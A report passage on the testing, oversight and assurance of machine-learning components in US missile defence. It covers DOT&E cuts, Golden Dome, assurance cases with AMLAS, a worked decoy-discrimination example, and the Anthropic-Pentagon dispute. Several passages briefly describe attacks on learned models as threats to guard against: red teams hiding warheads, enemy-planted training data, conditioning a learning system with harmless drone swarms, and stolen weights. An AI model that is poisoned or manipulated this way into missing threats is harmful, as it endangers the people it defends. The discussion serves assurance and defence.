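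Operational tests, in which military crews use the system under realistic conditions, have separate rules. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E is responsible for setting standards for such tests, and it approves the test plans of major programmes and any others on its oversight list. Each military service judges the plans for its remaining programmes.

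### The system-safety standard

Directive 3000.09 also requires developers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for preventing accidents. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, and then either reduce the risk or have a named official accept it. Except for eliminated hazards, the lowest probability on the standard's example scale is "improbable", meaning less than one in a million over the life of the item. That probability is far too low to show by live trials.

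Engineers can seldom work out such a probability for software, so the standard instead uses a measure of how much control the software has. This measure is highest when the software can cause an accident and nobody could detect the error and intervene in time. If the accident could also kill people, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests.

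A fire-control model in fully automatic mode would probably belong in that top category. But code analysis has limited value for a learned component, because an engineer could check every line of the code without finding out which tracks the model would fire at.

The standard is also about accidents. Shooting down an airliner is plainly an accident, while letting a warhead through usually counts as poor performance. The directive's definition of minimising failures has the same emphasis. Operational testing is therefore the main check on missed warheads, the error that matters most in a nuclear attack.

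### Britain and civil aviation

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for the organisation's use of AI, and it covers a system's whole life, from early research to disposal. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

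British and American rules differ more in safety practice. Under Defence Standard 00-56, a contractor must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An American developer can submit test results and hazard ratings, whereas a British one must also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. This makes it easier for a reviewer to notice if all the evidence came from one simulator. Like the American rules, the British rules do not set an error rate for learned components.

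Civil aviation has the strictest tradition of software approval, and its regulators have moved slowly on machine learning. The existing method requires engineers to trace every line of critical code back to a written requirement, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint group in 2019 to develop a process for learned software. The group planned to limit its first standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use.

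The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist a pilot or work in a team with one, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed rules. The 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning and more independent systems for later. The American guidebook and the planned SAE and EUROCAE standard also don't cover reinforcement learning, the method that researchers most often use for learned guidance and fire control.

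Some of the civil work would transfer well to missile defence. EASA, for example, asks developers to define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor the model for inputs outside them. But an airline can ground an aircraft when conditions fall outside the approved range, whereas missile defence operators must respond to an attack even if the decoys are unfamiliar.

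### Cuts at the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of testing scandals, including one over the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office can criticise a weapon without permission from the service buying it.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut staff and remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In November he explained his wider approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that waiting years for a weapon endangers troops more than receiving one with some faults. That may be true of a cheap drone that its makers can improve every month, but the argument is weaker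 for defence against nuclear missiles, where faults might first appear during an attack.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff who assess individual weapons said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had less of the secure space needed for classified work.

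According to audit figures reported by Military Times (2026), Hegseth's order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The oversight list had also shrunk, from 265 programmes to 173, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload because it excludes military staff and includes administrators.

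The reorganisation closed two directorates, one for missile defence, space and networked systems and one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Both would have dealt with a learned component in a missile defence system. DOT&E set up new units for space and cyber testing, and some experts may have moved to them. But staff told GAO that they now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can disrupt a discrimination model. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

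Rapid purchasing routes widen the gap in independent oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field a weapon sooner. In February 2026, DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts on its oversight list, and its staff feared the services might use the route to avoid operational tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing on every route, but no independent office has to approve the test plan for a programme that is not on the list.

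The Pentagon has a case for changing how it tests. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for faster, repeated testing that involves testers earlier and uses digital models of the weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The guidebook's main advice for AI is also to involve testers early, which takes more of their time. The projected saving of $300 million is about the cost of one midcourse intercept test.

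Lawmakers have repeatedly objected to the reorganisation of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging". Congress then passed a law for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The next year's request would nevertheless cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. DOT&E also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing.

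### Golden Dome's oversight

A Pentagon memo exempts Golden Dome from the usual oversight of the most expensive weapons programmes, on the grounds that it needs "a non-traditional acquisition approach", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. Guetlein has unusual freedom to award contracts and reports only to the deputy defense secretary, Stephen Feinberg. As deputy secretary, Feinberg can also waive the senior review under Directive 3000.09 in cases of urgent military need, if one of four other senior officials asks. If Golden Dome needed that review, he could therefore waive it for a programme he is directly responsible for.

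In Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* (2025), David Wright, an MIT physicist and critic of Golden Dome, said the programme is also exempt from "fly before you buy" rules, which are meant to stop the Pentagon from paying for weapons not shown to work. Golden Dome's managers see the flexibility as necessary. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), deputy director Marcia Holmes linked the programme's affordability to faster purchasing and to AI, which she said would "change how we deploy and use our weapons".

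Golden Dome's weapons must still be tested. Directive 3000.09 applies to them as to other weapons, and DOT&E must still review the Missile Defense Agency's test plans, one of which it rejected in December 2024. But other organisations are developing some of the weapons, such as the Space Force's orbital interceptors, and DOT&E's power over those test plans depends on whether the weapons count as major programmes or appear on its list. In October 2025 two Democratic lawmakers complained that DOT&E had dropped 94 of 251 programmes from the list, including several space and missile defence efforts that might belong to Golden Dome, according to *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

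Golden Dome may have been one reason for the cuts. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cited several unnamed sources who said Hegseth acted partly out of concern over the office's plans to oversee the programme's testing. CNN also reported that the order came shortly after the office disclosed those plans. But in his memo, Hegseth gave only efficiency and savings as reasons, and no public document confirms that Golden Dome was a factor.

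A Republican-led Senate committee's 2025 defence bill would have had DOT&E oversee an assessment of Golden Dome, but the version that the House passed had no similar language, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome* (2025).

The public has lost its main source of independent findings. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The lawmakers argued that Congress had always intended the reports to be public. The law they cited says that when a report is classified or restricted, the director must also give Congress an unrestricted version. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the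 end of August that the Pentagon was defending the cuts to the office as a way to save money. Outsiders learned of the gaps in the Missile Defense Agency's simulations from the annual reports. If the next report is not made public, they will not know whether the agency has closed those gaps before Golden Dome's first capability is due in 2028.

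## What an assurance case would have to show

None of these rules sets an error rate for a learned component, so anyone who wants to field such a component must argue that it works well enough for a particular job. An assurance case is a document that sets out that argument and the evidence for it. The safety case that Britain requires from defence contractors is one kind. In missile defence, an assurance case would have to cover missed warheads as well as accidents.

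### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the model flags at least 95% of warheads that travel with balloon decoys". The evidence might be simulation results, flight data or a mathematical proof. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim, for example that the simulated balloons are enough like real ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument, such as the discovery that every simulated balloon was colder than a real one would be.

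*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised each defeater, what it assumes and how badly it could damage the argument. Developers should also record why they dismiss a defeater, so that reviewers can check their reasons. The paper warns that superficial defeaters can inflate confidence, and that numerical confidence scores can create an "illusion of rigor". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that existing software tools mostly check a case's structure, such as whether every claim leads to some evidence, and do much less to assess the evidence itself.

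For a discrimination model, the most damaging defeater would probably be that one simulator produced both the training decoys and the test decoys. Developers could answer it with a flight test against decoys built by a separate team. If they cannot answer it, they should narrow the claim. No test could support a claim that the model finds a warhead inside a balloon that looks the same to every sensor as an empty one, so developers should exclude that attack from the case and tell commanders that it is excluded.

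### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method developed at the University of York. Engineers first work out how the component could contribute to an accident and what it must do to prevent one. They then turn this into requirements that testers can measure. For example, the requirement that a car locate pedestrians correctly at a crossing becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. The remaining stages cover data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds argument and evidence to the assurance case, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

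The method divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. A verification team keeps the third hidden until the developers release a model, because developers who saw it could correct the model's errors on those examples without fixing the general fault. The hidden set should concentrate on realistic cases that might make the model fail.

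The data must also cover the intended conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter. That would be harder to explain in missile defence, because an attacker can look for the gaps.

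AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the risk targets for the whole system as given. York's later SACE guidance covers the complete system in its surroundings, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, which helped to fund AMLAS. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and that it has informed defence guidance.

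### A worked case for discrimination

The case below is an illustration. All its thresholds are assumptions, and none comes from the Pentagon or a real system.

A learned model rates how likely each object in space is to be a warhead. Hand-written fire-control rules then send two interceptors at every object the model flags, but only if the object came from a missile that an officer has chosen to engage. The defence has 44 interceptors. The main claim is that the defence has at least an 85% chance of destroying any given warhead in an attack by up to ten missiles, each releasing one warhead and nine decoys of known types.

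Engineers can derive the model's tolerable error rates from that claim. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of hitting the object it flies at, two interceptors destroy a flagged warhead 91% of the time. The model must therefore flag at least 0.85 ÷ 0.91, or 93.4%, of warheads, and a requirement of 95% leaves a small margin. The stock of interceptors limits how many decoys the model may flag. If it flags a share f of them, the defence needs on average

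2 × 10 × (0.95 + 9f)

interceptors, which stays below 44 as long as f is below about 14%. With f at 10% the average is 37, but chance variation would push the demand above 44 in about 9% of attacks, so the fire-control rules need an order of priority for when interceptors run short.

A model could meet both limits and still leave the country badly exposed. If the defence has an independent 86% chance of destroying each warhead, its chance of destroying all ten is about 22%. Political leaders have to decide whether that is acceptable, and the case should include the number explicitly.

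An assurance case could start from the 30 safety concerns that Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) identified in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a Naval Postgraduate School study of a generic engagement that uses AI. The concerns range from failing to detect a threat to mistaking a miss for a kill. The researchers rated the risks by professional judgement because the systems were hypothetical. Four hazards matter most for the model in this example.

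| Hazard | Assumed limit | Evidence before approval | Response in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a warhead | 5% in every tested condition | Simulations checked against flights | Spare interceptors go to the highest-rated unflagged objects |
| Model flags decoys | 10% in every tested condition | The same simulations | Rules cap the interceptors sent at objects from one missile |
| Answer arrives late | Two seconds | Timed ground tests on the real computer | Existing discrimination rules take over |
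| Decoys are unlike any in training | Monitor notices 80% of such cases | Decoys from a separate team | Existing rules take over and the officer receives a warning |

Suppose testers must cover six families of decoy, in sunlight and darkness, with three radar arrangements, and with and without jamming. That makes 72 conditions. Testers should judge the model by its worst condition, because an attacker may choose it. A test of 59 runs with no misses allowed would reject too many good models, since a model that misses only 1% of warheads would fail it about 45% of the time. With 1,000 runs per condition, or 72,000 in all, testers can allow 38 misses in each condition and still claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate there is below 5%.

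Flight tests would mainly check the simulator, by comparing the measured signals with predictions that the simulation team had written down beforehand. At the Missile Defense Agency's planned pace, eight flights would take two years, and even if the model flagged the warhead in all eight, the flights alone would support a success rate of only 69%. People outside the developer's organisation would run these tests, because Hawkins and colleagues say testers should be more independent the more critical the model is. A red team with access to the model's weights would also have six months to try to make it discard a warhead.

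The model would then spend a year in "shadow deployment", receiving live sensor data while decisions still followed the existing rules. Engineers would learn how quickly it produces an output, how it rates satellites and debris, and how often the monitor raises an alarm. They would probably learn nothing about missed warheads, because there would be no attack.

The fallback would reduce the harm from an unfamiliar decoy but not remove it. Suppose such a decoy cuts the model's success in flagging warheads to 40%. The monitor detects the problem in 80% of engagements and hands over to the existing rules, which succeed 70% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64%. This is far below the required 95%, so the main claim could not extend to unfamiliar decoys.

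Approval would end if testers found a condition with a miss rate above 5%, if a red team found a repeatable way to hide a warhead, or if engineers discovered a simulator error that affected the evidence. It would also end if intelligence agencies reported a decoy outside the six families, or if someone stole the weights. The defence would keep working under its existing rules while the developers prepared a new case.

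### How the burden changes with the role

Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements for a learned component when another part of the system can catch its errors. They also tell engineers to consider how human overseers behave, including their tendency to trust automation too much.

When a model advises an operator, testers must measure their combined performance. Suppose a model misses 5% of warheads and the operator corrects half of those errors, but also wrongly overrules 3% of the model's correct answers. The combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 5.4%, slightly higher than the model's rate alone. Cruz and colleagues analysed a ballistic missile scenario in which the central problem was an AI recommendation that differed from the officers' plan. Several of the failures they listed involved a late human decision, so an assurance case would need timed exercises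 with real crews.

Steering an interceptor after launch calls for different evidence, because researchers usually train steering policies by reinforcement learning, and Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for such policies. In place of the three data sets, developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan. Any simulator must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the intended conditions.

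In one example, a learned policy controls a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal at least 60% of the time without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in dangerous areas. Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. By the same reasoning, a learned autopilot would have to meet a required hit rate for the whole interceptor, using the noisy target estimates it would receive in flight. Nobody can correct it in the last second, so developers need all the evidence before launch. However, a steering error usually wastes one interceptor, and developers can compare the policy directly with the conventional autopilot. They would still need proof that the learned autopilot cannot break the airframe or turn towards a friendly aircraft.

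A model that authorises launches needs the strongest evidence. Suppose a defence watches a million harmless tracks a year and the government will accept one mistaken launch in a century. The model may then fire at no more than one harmless track in 100 million. By the 3-divided-by-n rule, showing this would take 300 million harmless tracks without a mistake, which would take 300 years to observe.

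If officers switch on automatic firing for an average of one hour a year, the model would evaluate only about 11,400 tracks in a century, and about 34,000 error-free trials would be enough. But those trials would have to resemble a real attack, with jamming, debris and friendly aircraft nearby. The case would also have to show that officers switch on automatic firing only when they should.

A launch-authorising model would need better records too. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that automated military systems record what they observed and with what confidence, which options they scored, and which version of the model was running. It also proposes naming in advance the person who can override a decision and answer for it. Investigators could use these records to distinguish a bad choice from a reasonable one made on bad data, though only after the launch.

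### Approval after a change

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. In the worked case, some changes would reopen much more.

| Change | Why old evidence may fail | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Answers may change on any object | All 72 conditions, a comparison with the old version and new red-team attacks |
| New training data | Data may contain errors or examples an enemy planted | Data checks, then every test for retrained weights |
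| New or recalibrated sensor | The same object produces different measurements | Data checks, simulations and at least one live tracking test |
| New intelligence about decoys | The claim may no longer cover the likely attack | Requirements, conditions and simulations, even if the model is unchanged |
| New firing threshold outside the tested range | The balance between misses and wasted interceptors shifts | Error rates and fire-control tests |

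The weights should also stay fixed between approved updates. Cruz and colleagues describe an enemy who repeatedly sends harmless drone swarms past a ship whose system learns from what it sees. Once the system has learned to ignore them, the enemy sends an armed swarm that looks the same.

In wartime, delays also cause deaths. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud hit a barracks there. A good assurance case could save time by justifying advance approval of some changes, so that an officer could take only minutes to move the firing threshold within its tested range or return to the existing rules.

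A retrained model would need more work. A thousand computers could finish the 72,000 runs in under an hour if each run took 47 seconds, as in the commercial truck simulation described earlier. Checking the new simulated decoy would probably take longer, because engineers might have only a few combat recordings of the real one. Commanders could therefore approve the new model temporarily, perhaps for 14 days, once engineers had examined the cases where it disagreed with the old version. At first, the new model could choose the target for one interceptor in each pair while the old version chose for the other. Crews would keep the old version installed so they could restore it.

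### The case for fielding sooner

Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, thinks human reaction is already too slow for battle management. In an August 2025 talk, transcribed in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), she argued that a major power would launch many missiles from widely separated places while jamming communications, and that an officer in a central control room could not follow such an attack. She concluded that only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control" could respond in time, with data formatted for machines rather than people.

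Porter supported this with a calculation about one interceptor chasing one hypersonic glider. The interceptor's own sensor must find the target within about seven seconds of the last target update sent to it. This is a strong argument for automation after launch, which existing kill vehicles already have, but it does not show that an officer lacks time to approve the launch. Her broader point about the size of an attack better supports automatic launch, because a crew that could consider one missile carefully could not do so for fifty.

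Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a similar argument in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space". According to Pirate Wires, he suggested that AI could separate decoys from warheads and choose the weapon.

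Supporters can also point out that the midcourse system has shown it can stop only a few missiles with simple countermeasures, so a learned model does not have to be nearly perfect to improve on it. AMLAS accepts an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria. Comparing the model with the existing system can also take fewer trials than testing it against an absolute standard. Suppose testers run the old rules and the learned model on the same attacks and look only at those where exactly one is right. If the two were equally good, the learned model would be right in all of the first five such attacks only about 3% of the time.

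This is a good reason to field some learned components before anyone can show they meet an absolute standard. Waiting for 300 flights without a failure would leave a weaker defence in place for decades. But the comparison has to include the conditions an enemy would choose, and the urgent need for a model is not evidence that it works. Porter warned that the sensors would receive noisy and probably falsified data among many decoys, which are the conditions most likely to mislead a learned model. She said she saw no reason in physics why engineers could not succeed, but that does not show they have succeeded.

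### Unmeasured failures and escalation

Opponents of early fielding worry that a model with a better average could have a rare failure that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old rules identify the warhead 60% of the time against difficult decoys and the learned model 75%, but that the model may also have a hidden flaw that lets an attacker defeat it every time. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of hitting the object it flies at, the chance that a pair destroys a warhead depends on which system chooses each interceptor's target.

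| How the defence chooses targets for two interceptors | No hidden flaw | Attacker exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules choose both | 55% | 55% |
| Learned model chooses both | 68% | 0% |
| Old rules choose one and the model chooses the other | 72% | 42% |

The learned model alone is better on average if the chance of an exploited flaw is below 20%, but nobody can measure that chance well. Supporters of the model can reply that the old rules have unmeasured failures too, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Splitting the choice between the model and the old rules is better, because the defence benefits from the model without depending on it completely. The 72% figure assumes that the two methods make independent mistakes. If the old rules are right only when the model is also right, the figure falls to 65%, slightly below that of the model alone. Splitting the choice would still protect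 against a hidden flaw in the model.

Splitting the choice of target does nothing to prevent a mistaken launch. Cruz and colleagues note that firing at something harmless could provoke an enemy attack. The Space Review adds that an adversary may misread American intentions when automated systems act for reasons that even their owners can't reconstruct. An orbital interceptor that mistook a satellite launcher for a missile and destroyed it could start a war.

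Existing automatic defences are a much better precedent for firing automatically at objects about to hit a defended site than for firing automatically at missiles in their boost phase. Supporters argue that automatic defence is old and usually safe. The Navy's Phalanx gun fires at fast incoming objects without human approval, and Defense One (2025) points out that a ship in open water is unlikely to hit bystanders. Michael's argument about space relies on similar reasoning. But a Phalanx protects one ship at short range, whereas an orbital interceptor may have to fire at a rocket over another country before its destination is clear.

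### Reliability and the Anthropic dispute

Missile defence also came up in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose AI model Claude. Anthropic's contracts did not allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, and Michael had asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would help stop missiles flying towards the United States. Albergotti (2026) reported conflicting accounts of the reply in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael acknowledged that the company had offered exceptions, but said the Pentagon could not predict every future use and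 negotiate an exception for each.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. In its later lawsuit, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic stated that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

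These statements describe a general-purpose model, so they are weak evidence about a small classifier trained on radar records. They would be more relevant to a proposal to let a language model assign interceptors. A contract that permits the model's use in missile defence does not show that the model can do the job, and a developer's admission that it never tested the model for autonomous weapons would be a serious defeater that only tests in the intended role could answer.

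The dispute also raised the question of who controls the model after approval. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions. Anthropic disagreed, and a California judge had already found a parallel Pentagon action illegal. The company asked the appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). An assurance case for any outside supplier's model would need to identify everyone who can change its weights or usage limits, and show that no change can reach a weapon without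 a new approval.
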